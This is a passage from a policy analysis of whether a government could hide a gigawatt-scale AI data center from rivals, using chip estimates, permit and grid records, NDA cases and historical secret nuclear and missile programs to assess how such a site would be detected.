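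The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, later published a higher figure of 4.6 million, reported in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* ("China gets around US sanctions through the cloud"). About 1 million of these are rented, which leaves 3.6 million in China or bought for use there. Growth during 2026 probably explains part of the increase.

ChinaTalk also estimated the total from demand. Its analyst Nick Corvino calculated how many chips China would need to train its models and serve their users, and got a minimum of about 558,000 H100-equivalents. He then assumed that only 20 percent of China's chips are working at any moment, which gave 2.8 million, the same as the supply estimate. But he considers anything from 10 to 30 percent reasonable, which would put the total between 1.9 and 5.6 million. The agreement therefore gives little extra support to either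 estimate.

Estimates of China's share of the world total vary for similar reasons. Epoch AI puts it at just over 5 percent based on ownership and about 10 percent based on customs records and domestic production. In Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*, China has 15 percent of the capacity of the computing clusters researchers had found as of May 2025. Federal Reserve staff (2026) who used Epoch AI's cluster data described the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

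Chips rented abroad can't fill a secret campus in China, so only chips in the country count. A 1 GW site with Huawei's chips would have taken about a quarter of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents there in early 2026, or about an eighth of IFP's later figure of 3.6 million. Diverting that many would probably leave Chinese AI companies short, and a rival that followed their purchases and complaints might notice. The American government would need a much smaller share of its country's chips, so chip accounting constrains China more than it constrains the United States.

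### Transformers, turbines and chillers

Of the builder's purchases, chips are the best evidence of AI work. Electrical and cooling equipment shows only that someone is preparing for a very large load, but the builder often has to order it years before the chips arrive.

The reference site would need at least five large transformers of 300 MW each to bring in 1.3 GW, plus spares. Each weighs a hundred tonnes or more and usually travels by special railcar, heavy trailer or barge. American buyers have often waited two years or longer for delivery. The United States imports most of its large transformers, so a rival could learn about an American order by recruiting someone at a foreign manufacturer or breaking into its network. China makes its own, and its state grid companies buy so many that five more would hardly stand out.

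A project that generated its own power might order three of the largest gas turbines, or dozens of small ones like those at Southaven. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large turbines, and they publish their order backlogs for investors. A builder could avoid ordering turbines by taking over an existing power station.

Chillers are less distinctive because hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same machines. Koopmanschap and Barten describe air-cooled chillers as units of a few hundred tons of cooling capacity (a ton is about 3.5 kilowatts). At 300 tons each, the reference site would need about 1,100 of them to provide roughly 1,200 MW of cooling. That is an unusually large order for one customer, but a government could divide it among several apparently unrelated buyers. It could also choose warm-water cooling and buy few chillers or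 none.

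## Public records, hiring and human sources

A government that manages to buy its chips and transformers discreetly still needs land, electricity and thousands of workers. Acquiring most of these creates public records in the United States, and in any country it involves people who may talk. American developers have used confidentiality agreements, and shell companies that hide the buyer's name, to keep such details quiet, but the details often came out early. A government would have stronger tools, including the power to prosecute people who talk, but it would face more determined opponents than the neighbors and competitors those developers were hiding from.

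### Asking for a gigawatt

A developer that wants 1.3 GW from the American grid has to ask the local utility for an interconnection. The details vary between utilities and states, but the process usually goes like this:

1. **Application.** The developer gives the utility the site's location, its peak load and a schedule for when it will need the power, and pays a deposit. The utility normally keeps this confidential.
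2. **Study.** Engineers add the load to a computer model of the grid and check whether any line or transformer would overload, including after another one fails. A load of 1.3 GW would probably affect neighboring systems, so their engineers would see the figures too.
3. **Queue.** Requests wait their turn, because each study depends on the projects ahead of it. Federal rules require grid operators to publish their queues of proposed power plants. Practice for large loads varies, and outsiders may see only a regional total.
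4. **Upgrades.** The utility decides which lines and substations it must build. Other customers may share the cost, so these plans often go before a regional planning body or a state regulator in public.
5. **Contract and connection.** The developer signs a supply contract, which the regulator may have to approve, and the utility builds the connection.

Transmission upgrade plans revealed the size of a project in Mason County, Kentucky. An NBC News investigation, *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025), found July 2025 records from the East Kentucky Power Cooperative showing that a new customer had asked for upgrades to supply a "2.2 gigawatt data center load" by 2031. Anyone reading those records could learn the project's purpose, size, rough location and schedule about six years ahead. Yet officials had refused NBC's request for local documents, because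 Kentucky exempts records about a company's possible location until its interest becomes public.

However, developers often apply in several places for one project and then build in one of them or none, so a rival that followed up every large request would waste a lot of effort.

### Other paperwork

Generating power on site would avoid most of the interconnection process but would require an air permit. An American application for gas turbines typically lists their number, type and fuel use, and the public usually gets at least 30 days to comment on a large plant. A reader can multiply the number of turbines by their capacity to estimate the site's generating capacity, although the permit for the Southaven turbines shows that the equipment on the ground can differ from what is listed. A site that discharges cooling water into a river needs a federal water permit, with a similar notice period.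 A dry-cooled site would mostly avoid this requirement.

Building records can be detailed. Texas requires builders to register commercial projects so that the state can check access for disabled people. Voltgrid News' *Galaxy Digital Registers $1.3B, 349,594 sq ft Helios 5 Building in Texas* (2026) describes one registration that listed the floor area, the cost and a completion date of June 2028. An analyst could guess the building's purpose from its floor area and cost, which works out at about $3,700 per square foot, many times that of an ordinary warehouse.

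Developers can make public records harder to find. Tom's Guide's *How to tell if Big Tech is secretly building* describes applications that use phrases such as "light industrial" instead of "data center." In Farmington, Minnesota, an environmental group told NBC that planning had gone on for six months before residents knew the project was a data center. An intelligence service would do better to search for large plots, large electrical loads and unusual costs than for particular words.

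### Nondisclosure agreements and shell companies

Kainz reviewed more than 30 data center proposals in 14 states and found that in most of them, local officials had signed nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies. A shell company exists mainly on paper and can keep the real owner's name out of the records. Eric Bonds, a sociologist, found NDAs in 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centers.

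In Mason County, a man who would not give his name offered a family $10 million for their 250-acre farm if they signed an NDA. They refused. Eighteen of the 20 landowners who received offers signed purchase contracts. Five months after the farm offer, officials said publicly that a data center developer was scouting the county, but the company's name was still secret when NBC published its article.

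A leak to a local news outlet revealed Amazon's Project Blue, near Tucson, Arizona, and NBC later obtained a county memo about it through a public records request. In Ohio, Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* linked a Delaware-registered company to Meta, but said only that the company "appears to be a front." In Saint Charles, Missouri, the backers of a 440-acre project withdrew after protests without revealing which large technology company was behind it.

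These cases suggest that an owner's name is easier to hide than a site's location. A shell company can hide the owner's name indefinitely, but neighbors will notice someone buying several farms.

NDAs also increase the number of people who know the secret. Louisiana's economic development secretary, Susan Bourgeois, said the agreements let officials bring more people into confidential discussions, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). For one Louisiana project, the signers included at least five state senators, the parish assessor and every member of a development board. These people would be attractive targets for a foreign intelligence service, since they know the details and few are likely to have had security training.

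Developers may also find it harder to keep projects secret. In August 2026, Pennsylvania's governor banned such NDAs at the agencies he oversees, and legislators in several states have proposed bans. Officials in West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana, signed no NDAs for a $10 billion data center and posted the project's documents online.

### Applied Digital's unnamed site

Applied Digital, a Dallas company, builds data centers and leases them to large technology companies. On 22 January 2026, it announced that it had broken ground on Delta Forge 1, a campus with 430 MW of utility power and up to 300 MW of IT power (Applied Digital, 2026). It gave the location only as "a strategic southern U.S. market." When The Register, a technology news site, asked why, chief executive Wes Cummins said the company was not hiding anything and that small towns were not ready for national attention, according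 to Tom's Hardware's *New AI data center buildout being done in secret location*. He planned to name the place by February.

A local newspaper published the location of Delta Forge 1 on the day Applied Digital announced the project. *England negotiating with digital infrastructure firm* (Butler, 2026) cited sources "independent of each other" who said that Applied Digital was behind a proposal code-named Project Lightning. The site was 672 acres beside Interstate 49 near Boyce, Louisiana, a town of about 1,000 people. Another local outlet had reported the land sale in December. Butler also found that the company had registered a subsidiary called APLD ALX-1 LLC on 6 January. APLD is Applied Digital's stock ticker, and ALX presumably stands for Alexandria, the nearest city. The article did not name Delta Forge 1, but both it and the company's announcement mentioned about 200 permanent jobs,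 so a reader who saw both could have connected them.

In mid-March, 10/12 Industry Report's *Could Rapides Parish be home to Louisiana’s next big data center project?* pointed to the land purchase, a special development district covering the plot, and job advertisements in Alexandria for data center staff. Rapides Parish Journal's *Construction at Boyce data center site along I-49* (2026) described a large white tent visible from the highway. Tax officials had also reclassified the land from agricultural to industrial and raised its assessed value almost a hundredfold, from $257,350 to $25.3 million.

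The state confirmed the project on 26 May (Muller 2026, *$3.6 billion AI data center campus planned for Rapides Parish*), four months after the local newspaper had located it. In its announcement, *Central Louisiana Secures $3.6 Billion Applied Digital AI Factory Campus*, Louisiana Economic Development named the electricity supplier but not the technology company that would use the site.

The project had stayed secret for much longer while it existed only on paper. Some officials signed NDAs in December 2024, but one resident told NPR, in the article Michigan Public carried, that he and others started hearing rumors toward the end of 2025. The location became public within weeks of the land purchase. A national project could probably keep its planning secret for a year or more, but local people would likely notice once it bought land or started work, unless it built somewhere with few residents.

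Applied Digital repeated the practice in June 2026 when it announced a 210 MW lease at Delta Forge 2 in "a new southern state" (Applied Digital, 2026). Baxtel's industry directory page *Applied Digital* now lists the campus in Tuscaloosa, Alabama.

### Workers and suppliers

The Boyce project expects 1,000 to 1,500 construction jobs for 300 MW of IT power. At the same ratio, the reference site would need about 3,300 to 5,000 workers. Abilene's ratio of 3,000 workers for 824 MW suggests a similar number. The peak would be higher if the government built all the buildings at once to save time.

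Few of these workers would need to know what the computers were for, but an electrician could tell that the building had far more power and liquid cooling than any warehouse, and workers from other data center projects would probably recognize it as a data center. The workers would also need housing, food and transport, possibly in a remote place, so traders and drivers would notice them. Their phones could also reveal the site. In 2018, a public map of exercise routes from the fitness app Strava showed the outlines of American military bases abroad. A builder can ban phones on site, but phones switching off together at the same gate each morning are also a clue.

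Running the site takes fewer people. Applied Digital expects about 200 permanent staff at Boyce, or roughly 700 when scaled to the reference site, though larger sites may need fewer people per megawatt. Recruiting them leaves evidence: the Alexandria advertisements helped local reporters, and a job advertisement first pointed to DeepSeek's plans in Ulanqab. A government could instead recruit through agencies or transfer staff from companies it trusts.

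AI researchers are a smaller group and easier to follow, because they publish papers, attend conferences and list their employers online. If a dozen specialists in training models on very large clusters left for an employer that nobody could identify, a rival would notice. In 1942, a Soviet physicist noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. A similar halt in AI papers would be weaker evidence today, because leading AI companies already withhold most details of their best models. A national project could also hide its hiring by leaving researchers on their old employers' payrolls.

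Suppliers like to advertise large jobs. Cleco, the utility serving Boyce, called the project the largest economic development opportunity in its history. Applied Digital has a documentary series showing how it builds its campuses. A secret project would forbid such publicity, but listed companies would still have legal duties to their investors. American accounting rules require a company to disclose when one customer provides 10 percent or more of its revenue, though not the customer's name. A single order for a gigawatt-scale project could easily reach that share at a small supplier of cooling equipment.

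### Whistleblowers, agents and interception

Whistleblowers who object to the project, or recruited agents acting for money, out of loyalty or under pressure, could reveal things that satellites cannot, such as who owns the site, what the computers are training and whether the training is working. The risk depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

If each person who knew the site's purpose had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of telling a rival, the chance that at least one would do so within two years would be about 55 percent if 4,000 people knew and 8 percent if 400 did. If the annual chance were 1 in 1,000, those figures would be over 99.9 percent and 55 percent. These are only illustrations, because nobody knows the real rate for an AI project and people in one organization influence each other. In this simple model, cutting the number of people who know by a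 factor of ten reduces the risk as much as making each of them ten times less likely to talk.

American AI companies do not appear well protected against spies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) is based on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and AI company staff. Harris and Harris conclude that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American AI companies and that Silicon Valley gossip is a surprisingly good guide to what will happen next. They also argue that China may know more about OpenAI's progress than the American government does, because American agencies do not spy on American companies.

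Harris and Harris cite documented cases, including a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms and Chinese hackers who stole a Microsoft key that gave access to customers' cloud data. These cases show serious attempts and some successes, but not that every company is compromised. Harris and Harris also rely heavily on unnamed sources and want the government to take a larger role in securing AI research. If they are even partly right that AI companies are compromised, a national project that moved these companies' staff and computers to a new site would start with its secrets already exposed.

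A rival could intercept the email of a contractor, a utility or a local official without recruiting anyone inside the project, and all of these targets probably have weaker security than the site itself. Harris and Harris note that Chinese hackers have broken into major American internet providers. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the American National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's network years before Huawei became China's main supplier of AI chips. Encryption hides the content of messages, but records of who contacts whom may still show that several companies have started dealing with the same unexplained customer.

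### What verification researchers expect

Researchers who study how countries could verify an AI agreement disagree about how useful human sources would be. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective, because both have strong precedents and can test many kinds of claims. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats whistleblowing, staff interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification. It describes the first two as relatively simple but rates the effectiveness of all three as unclear.

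The disagreement is mostly about how governments would select and control their staff. A whistleblower program depends on the number and loyalty of the people involved, and an interview depends on whether they can lie undetected. Better lie detection might help, though *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that governments could abuse it. A country can gather intelligence without the other side's cooperation, but it may not be able to show its evidence to others without exposing its sources.

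Whistleblower programs and interviews work best under a treaty, which might give employees a protected way to report violations and give inspectors the right to question employees. Without a treaty, a person who contacts a foreign government about a secret site commits a serious crime, and interviews would not happen.

Tracking where specialists work and which employers are hiring them could start without any agreement. It would produce false alarms, since companies also recruit in secret. No one has published a trial of any of these methods on an AI project whose operators were trying to hide it, so researchers are relying mostly on experience with nuclear and other arms agreements.

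### Watching the United States and watching China

A Chinese analyst could have located Delta Forge 1 by reading a free local newspaper. In the United States, reporters can ask awkward questions, residents can sue, and courts rarely stop newspapers from publishing secrets. Chinese intelligence services can supplement these public sources with their own hackers and agents.

American intelligence services have a harder job in China. Local media answer to the authorities, and a 2023 revision of the counter-espionage law widened the range of documents whose collection can count as spying. Human sources are also at greater risk. According to press reports in 2017, China killed or imprisoned around 20 CIA informants between 2010 and 2012. Chinese authorities reportedly advised leading AI researchers in 2025 to avoid traveling to the United States, so a researcher's absence from American conferences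 would be weak evidence of secret work.

Some information about Chinese data centers is still public. Strider and SCSP used provincial plans, tenders and company publicity to identify more than 200 AI data centers, and Bloomberg found the Xinjiang projects in local investment approvals. Officials publish such information because they want investment and credit for attracting it, as Louisiana's officials do when they praise Applied Digital. A secret national project would not need to attract investors, and the central government could order local officials to publish nothing.

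The difference between the United States and China matters most for a site that a government designs to be secret from the start. Both governments could remove many of the records, but China could also keep its local newspapers silent. American services would then have to depend more on satellites, interception and a few well-placed sources.

### What a government could classify or exempt

In the United States, putting the site on federal land would avoid creating several public records. The government would not have to buy land, and a federal facility there would not need local zoning approval or a property tax deal. The government could also classify the contracts and prosecute staff who disclosed secrets, which a company cannot do under an NDA.

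| Signature | What the US government could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Land purchase, zoning, local taxes | Build on federal land | Visible clearing and construction |
| Grid connection | Restrict access to detailed grid plans | Engineers at several utilities who know the load |
| Air and water permits | Have the president exempt a federal site, a year at a time | Exhaust, warm water and reports to Congress |
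| Suppliers' accounts | Excuse companies from some bookkeeping duties on national security grounds | Unusual growth in sales |
| Job advertisements | Recruit privately among people with security clearances | Specialists who change jobs or disappear from public work |
| Construction workers | Require secrecy agreements and ban phones | Housing, traffic and conversation |

An exemption can itself attract attention. In the 1990s, former workers at the secret base at Groom Lake, Nevada, better known as Area 51, sued over the burning of toxic waste there. In 1995 President Clinton exempted the base from having to disclose classified information under a waste law. The published order, which presidents renewed every year, confirmed the base's location by naming the Air Force's "operating location near Groom Lake, Nevada."

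The money would also be hard to hide completely. The United States publishes its total intelligence budget, which has recently been a little over $100 billion a year. Paying $38 billion for the reference site over two or three years would add roughly 12 to 18 percent to that total, enough for a rival to notice unless the government spread the cost among other departments or had companies pay for the site. If companies paid, their investors, lenders and auditors would have reason to ask what the money was for.

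## Earlier secret programs and how they were discovered

Unlike the developers whose projects leaked, governments that built secret nuclear plants and missile bases could classify contracts and close off regions. Enough is now public about some of these programs to establish roughly what rival governments learned about them, when and how.

### Oak Ridge

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual model for a secret national AI project. Its largest site was at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where several plants enriched uranium, raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. HowStuffWorks' *Oak Ridge, Tennessee* describes how the government chose a thinly populated area near hydroelectric dams, bought out the farmers without telling them why, and gave the town a rural-sounding name. Planners expected 30,000 residents, but the town had 75,000 by 1945, according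 to Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Oak Ridge, TN*.

Kenneth Nichols, the Manhattan Project's district engineer, claimed that Oak Ridge used one-seventh of all the electricity generated in the United States, and the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge Wayside* still quotes him. Reed checked the claim against wartime records in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*. In August 1945, the month of heaviest use, the site consumed about 200 million kilowatt-hours, an average of 269 MW. That was about 0.9 percent of the roughly 22.7 billion kilowatt-hours the country was generating each month. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power company, whose capacity was about eight times what Oak Ridge could draw.

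How well the Manhattan Project stayed secret depended on the rival. Germany and Japan had no satellites, could not fly reconnaissance aircraft to Tennessee and back, and had few working agents in the United States. By most accounts, neither knew of Oak Ridge or how close the Americans were to a bomb. Britain was holding and secretly recording German physicists, who at first doubted the news of Hiroshima.

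Soviet agents began reporting from inside British bomb research in 1941 and from inside the American project soon afterward. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and George Koval, who monitored radiation at Oak Ridge, also worked for Soviet intelligence. When President Truman hinted to Stalin in July 1945 that he had a powerful new weapon, Stalin already knew about the project. Oak Ridge is therefore good evidence that agents can expose a secret program, but it is almost no evidence of whether overhead images can.

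### Iraq's electromagnetic plants

Iraq began a secret enrichment program after Israeli aircraft bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, describe what they and other United Nations inspectors found after the 1991 Gulf War. They estimate that the program employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers and cost $5 billion to $10 billion over ten years.

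Iraq relied mainly on calutrons, the machines that had used most of Oak Ridge's electricity. A calutron fires a beam of uranium ions through a magnetic field, which bends the lighter isotope's path more sharply. Other countries had abandoned calutrons long ago as inefficient, and Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* reports that most experts had expected Iraq to use centrifuges. Davis and Kay call this a major intelligence error. The physicist Gsponer (2001) says in *Iraq's calutrons* that he had worked out Iraq's plan in 1979, but he did not write his report until 1995, so his claim is hard to check.

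Iraq built its main calutron plant at Tarmiya, 45 kilometers north of Baghdad. The process building measured about 80 by 120 meters and drew power from a 175 MW substation on site through about 130 transformers. Much of this would have been hard to recognize from above because the cables ran underground. The plant also lacked the air defenses and rows of fences that analysts expect around a weapons site. Iraq had instead made the surrounding area a military exclusion zone.

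American forces knew about the buildings during the war but thought they might be a centrifuge or missile factory. An aircraft diverted from another mission hit the largest one with a few rockets. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people removing equipment, which convinced the Americans that the site was important. They destroyed it and an identical complex at Ash Sharqat, still without knowing what either was for.

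In May 1991, an Iraqi who said he was an electrical engineer defected and described a huge project to enrich uranium with calutrons. Inspectors at Tarmiya then realized that the main building's power supply and layout matched his account. On 28 June they arrived without notice at a military compound in Fallujah, climbed a water tower and saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. They chased and photographed the convoy, and Iraq soon declared its enrichment work. Eight of the 70 calutrons planned for Tarmiya's main building had been running when the Gulf War began. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*, Iraq declared that the plant had made about 685 grams of uranium at an average enrichment of 3 percent, while a bomb normally needs many kilograms at around 90 percent.

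Iraq's purchases did not reveal its secret uranium enrichment program. Iraq ordered the iron cores for its magnets from European foundries as rough castings, in the name of its state electricity company, and machined them at home. Export rules did not cover most of the other parts, and the case study *EMIS Procurement* calls the buying strategy highly successful at keeping the program secret. Iraq also rejected another enrichment method, gaseous diffusion, partly because it feared the orders would attract attention. The builder of an AI site could not disguise chip orders the way Iraq disguised its magnet cores, because no ordinary supplier sells half-finished AI chips.

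### Natanz

Iran designed its plant at Natanz to hold over 50,000 centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the isotopes of uranium gas, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Update 2003* (2003). The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group, revealed the site at a press conference in Washington on 14 August 2002, according to its *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002). The group said Iran had passed the plant off as a project to stop the spread of the desert and managed it through a front company.

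The group correctly located the site but mistakenly described it as a factory for reactor fuel. Iran Watch reports that the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), an American research organization, used the group's rough directions to find a commercial image of the site from 16 September 2002. Albright and Hinderstein (2002) concluded in *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities*, from the shape of the buildings and from other sources, that it was most likely a centrifuge plant. Iran had not necessarily broken its inspection agreement by keeping quiet, because it had to open a new plant to inspectors only six months before nuclear material arrived.

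American intelligence probably knew about Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz before the press conference. The arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis makes this case in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006). He cites a December 2002 trade press report that American analysts had suspected an enrichment plant there for about a year, based on reconnaissance images and purchasing records. Around June 2002, the United States gave the site's coordinates to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Lewis also points to a later book's claim that the United States had recruited a member of the smuggling network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran. Much of this comes from officials who had a reason to deny that they had been surprised. But the IAEA's director confirmed the timing of the tip, about two months before the press conference.

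### Al-Kibar

Syria began building a reactor near the village of Al-Kibar, in its eastern desert, in about 2001, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 6 September 2007. American intelligence officials explained how they had identified it in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). Their account runs over six years:

1. From 2001, they knew of contacts between North Korean nuclear specialists and senior Syrians, and by 2003 they judged that the contacts were probably nuclear-related. They didn't know where any work was taking place.
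2. In 2005, they received indications of a joint project somewhere in the Dayr az Zawr region.
3. Analysts searched images of the region and found a large unidentified building near the Euphrates. It already looked complete from outside, and one official said it was hard to work out its purpose by looking at it.
4. In spring 2007, they obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some inside the building while it was under construction. Analysts matched the windows, doors and ducts to the satellite images and concluded that it was a reactor.

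The Syrians had added thin outer walls and a false roof to hide a shape that resembled North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. The building had no visible cooling system because pipes brought water up a canyon from the river to an underground tank. Like Tarmiya, the site looked unprotected. After the strike, President Assad asked whether it was logical to leave a nuclear site without anti-aircraft guns (AP, 2008).

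The officials did not say who took the photographs. Israel's foreign intelligence chief had briefed the White House on the reactor in April 2007, according to Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor*. Outside analysts lagged far behind both governments. Seven months after the strike, in Arms Control Wonk's *First Evidence BoE Was a Reactor* (2008), Lewis welcomed the first public evidence that the building, which he still called the "Box on the Euphrates", had been a reactor.

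### The Chinese silo fields

In June 2021, researchers in California reported that China was building about 120 silos for long-range missiles in the desert near Yumen, in Gansu province. The Washington Post first published the finding in *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021). Lewis and Eveleth write in *Chinese ICBM Silos* that they recognized the large domed shelters that crews put over each pit, having seen the same kind at a known missile training area. They relied on near-daily satellite images with 3-meter pixels from the company Planet. They say they could not have found the site from sharper images alone, because each covered only about 30 square miles and the site spread over about 700.

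Others quickly used the same clue. On 26 July, the Federation of American Scientists announced a field of about 110 silos near Hami, in Xinjiang. Its report, *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field*, dates the start of that work to March 2021. According to the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*, an American air force research institute reported a third field, in Inner Mongolia, on 12 August. Construction there had begun only in April or May.

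The builders did little to disguise the sites. Arise News' *China building second nuclear missiles base, analysts say* reported that a state newspaper had relayed a suggestion that the pits were wind turbine foundations. China did not come close to acknowledging the silos until 2026, in a state television documentary described in Mondo's *Kina konačno priznala!* ("China finally admits it!").

Private analysts were the first to tell the public about China's missile expansion, as CNAS's *Commercial satellites — not U.S. intelligence — revealed China's missile program* (2021) points out. The U.S. government may have known earlier. Two months before the Yumen report, the admiral in charge of American nuclear forces told Congress of a "breathtaking expansion" in China that included more long-range missiles.

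Five years later, outsiders still disagree about what the fields contain. Kristensen and Korda (2021) counted about 40 silos in the Inner Mongolia field and warned that it could grow, and ANI's *China's opaque nuclear-weapon ambitions raise red flags* now puts the number at 90. The three fields have about 320 silos, and the Pentagon believes China has loaded more than 100 of them. The rest may be empty, as in the missile shell game the United States planned in the late 1970s. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, put China's whole stockpile at about 600 warheads.

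### Which secrets fell first

The table gives the approximate date when the rival learned each fact, and the source.

| Program and rival | Existence | Location | Purpose | Size | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Germany and Japan | August 1945, US announcement | August 1945, US announcement | August 1945, US announcement | August 1945 or later | August 1945, the bomb itself |
| Oak Ridge, Soviet Union | 1941–42, agents | during the war, agents | 1941–42, agents | during the war, agents | during the war, agents |
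| Iraq's calutrons, United States | 1991, defector | by early 1991, images | mid-1991, defector and inspectors | mid-1991, inspectors | mid-1991, inspectors |
| Natanz, United States | about 2001, agent and purchases | by mid-2002, images | by mid-2002, images and purchases | by 2003, inspectors | 2003, inspectors |
| Al-Kibar, United States | 2001–03, contacts between specialists | 2005–06, images | spring 2007, ground photographs | spring 2007, ground photographs | August 2007, images |
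| Yumen silos, public analysts | June 2021, images | June 2021, images | June 2021, images | silos in 2021, missiles still uncertain | from 2021, images |

Rivals usually learned from people that a program existed before they found the site. In Iraq, however, American forces bombed the plant before they knew that the calutron program existed. At Yumen, analysts learned almost everything at once, because a silo's purpose is clear from its shape.

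Purchases alone exposed none of these programs, though they added to the evidence about Natanz. They can also mislead. In 2002, American analysts took Iraq's orders for aluminum tubes as evidence of a new centrifuge program, but the tubes were for artillery rockets.

Analysts often had an image of the site and misread or overlooked it. They mistook Tarmiya for a different kind of factory and could not identify the building at Al-Kibar. Lewis and Eveleth first dated the start of construction at Yumen to February 2021, then found they had missed work going back to March 2020. American analysts also missed India's preparations for its 1998 nuclear tests. Natanz is the main exception. American analysts appear to have read their images of it correctly, but they already had purchasing records and probably an informant.

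The time from the start of construction to discovery ranged from months to years. Public analysts found Hami in under five months and Yumen in about fifteen. American officials needed about six years to establish Al-Kibar's purpose, and Iraq's calutron work, which began in 1982, stayed secret for nine years. The Abilene campus took 16 months to begin computing and should take 29 months to complete. On that schedule, a project hidden for as long as Al-Kibar would have been running for years before a rival understood its purpose, while one found as quickly as Hami would still have been under construction.

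### Programs that nobody found

These programs are known because someone exposed or announced them. The list omits any program that is still secret, so it cannot be used to calculate how often secrecy succeeds, and it makes secrets seem to last less time than they do. A list drawn up in 1990 would have omitted Iraq's calutron program, which was then eight years old.

Some secret programs stayed partly hidden for years, which suggests that others might never have been discovered. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before its president disclosed the program in 1993. Other countries had suspected a weapons program since at least 1977, when a Soviet satellite photographed a test site in the Kalahari, but they did not know how many bombs South Africa had built or that it had dismantled them. The Soviet Union developed biological weapons from the 1970s through Biopreparat,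 an organization that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine maker and employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments knew little about its scale until one of its directors defected in 1989.

Biopreparat may be the best precedent for a secret AI project, because an ordinary civilian business concealed it. An insider who left the country exposed it, as also happened with the calutrons.

Official accounts add another source of bias. The agencies that solved the Al-Kibar case chose what to release in their 2008 briefing. Intelligence services may also have found other programs and kept quiet to protect their sources. If so, secrecy has failed more often than the public record shows.

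### Better satellites, more power and an ordinary business

Commercial satellites have improved greatly since most of these discoveries. In 2002, ISIS needed an informant's directions and a lucky archive picture to find Natanz. Planet's satellites now photograph most land almost daily at 3 meters a pixel. At that resolution, a campus the size of the one in Abilene would fill about 390,000 pixels. A government could hardly clear several square kilometers without the work showing up in these images.

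Someone still has to notice and understand that record. *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos* (Torode, Chen and Kawoosa, May 2026) described a large group of military sites near Hami. ANI reports that two of these complexes lie 140 and 230 kilometers from the silo field, that China built them over about six years, and that their purpose remains unclear. They were near one of the world's most closely studied military sites, yet the public learned of them only when they were largely built. A single data center would be harder to recognize than 120 identical domes in a grid.

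The reference site would need far more power than any of these programs.

| | Power | Reference site's 1,300 MW compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, August 1945 | 269 MW average | about 5 times |
| Tarmiya | 175 MW substation | about 7 times |
| Natanz, if finished | perhaps 25 MW | about 50 times |
| Al-Kibar | about 25 MW of heat | about 50 times |

The Natanz figure assumes 500 watts for each centrifuge, including cooling, which is probably too high. The figure for Al-Kibar is the usual estimate for the Yongbyon reactor, which American officials thought was similar in size. Oak Ridge came closest to the reference site, but the rivals it was hidden from could not observe it from above. There is therefore no historical test of whether modern sensors would find a secret site that must shed a gigawatt of heat.

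In national statistics, however, the reference site would stand out less than Oak Ridge did. Even at full load all year, it would use about 0.3 percent of American electricity or 0.1 percent of China's. Fewer people could also defect, because the site would need perhaps 5,000 construction workers, compared with 27,000 employees in Iraq's program and 75,000 residents at Oak Ridge.

The biggest difference between secret nuclear programs and a secret AI project is how much a rival learns by identifying the building. An undeclared enrichment plant or plutonium reactor has few innocent explanations, though some doubt can remain. At Al-Kibar, American officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor but only low confidence that it was part of a weapons program, because they had found no other parts of such a program. Data centers are legal and common, and governments openly encourage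 companies to build them. Someone who photographed the racks inside one could identify the chips, but not whose model they were training or how good it was.

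## Underground siting

Syria put false walls around its reactor, and Iraq buried the cables at its Tarmiya plant. A government could go further and put a whole AI data center inside a mountain. The rock would hide the floor area, the rows of racks, and the roofs and steel frames that analysts use to date construction. But the site would still need 1.3 GW of electricity and give off as much heat, and both would have to cross the surface somewhere.

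### How much rock the builder must remove

The volume of rock to be excavated depends mostly on how much room the builder leaves around the reference site's 6,700 racks. Each rack draws roughly 150 kilowatts, including its share of the networking equipment's power. These estimates assume halls 10 meters high.

| Design | Floor area per rack | Total floor area | Rock removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightly packed | 10 m² | 0.07 km² | 0.7 million m³ |
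| Compact AI facility | 30 m² | 0.2 km² | 2 million m³ |
| Same floor area as Abilene | 66 m² | 0.44 km² | 4.4 million m³ |

The middle row scales up the 2,000 square meters that Koopmanschap and Barten give for a 10 MW facility. Access tunnels and shafts would add to all three estimates.

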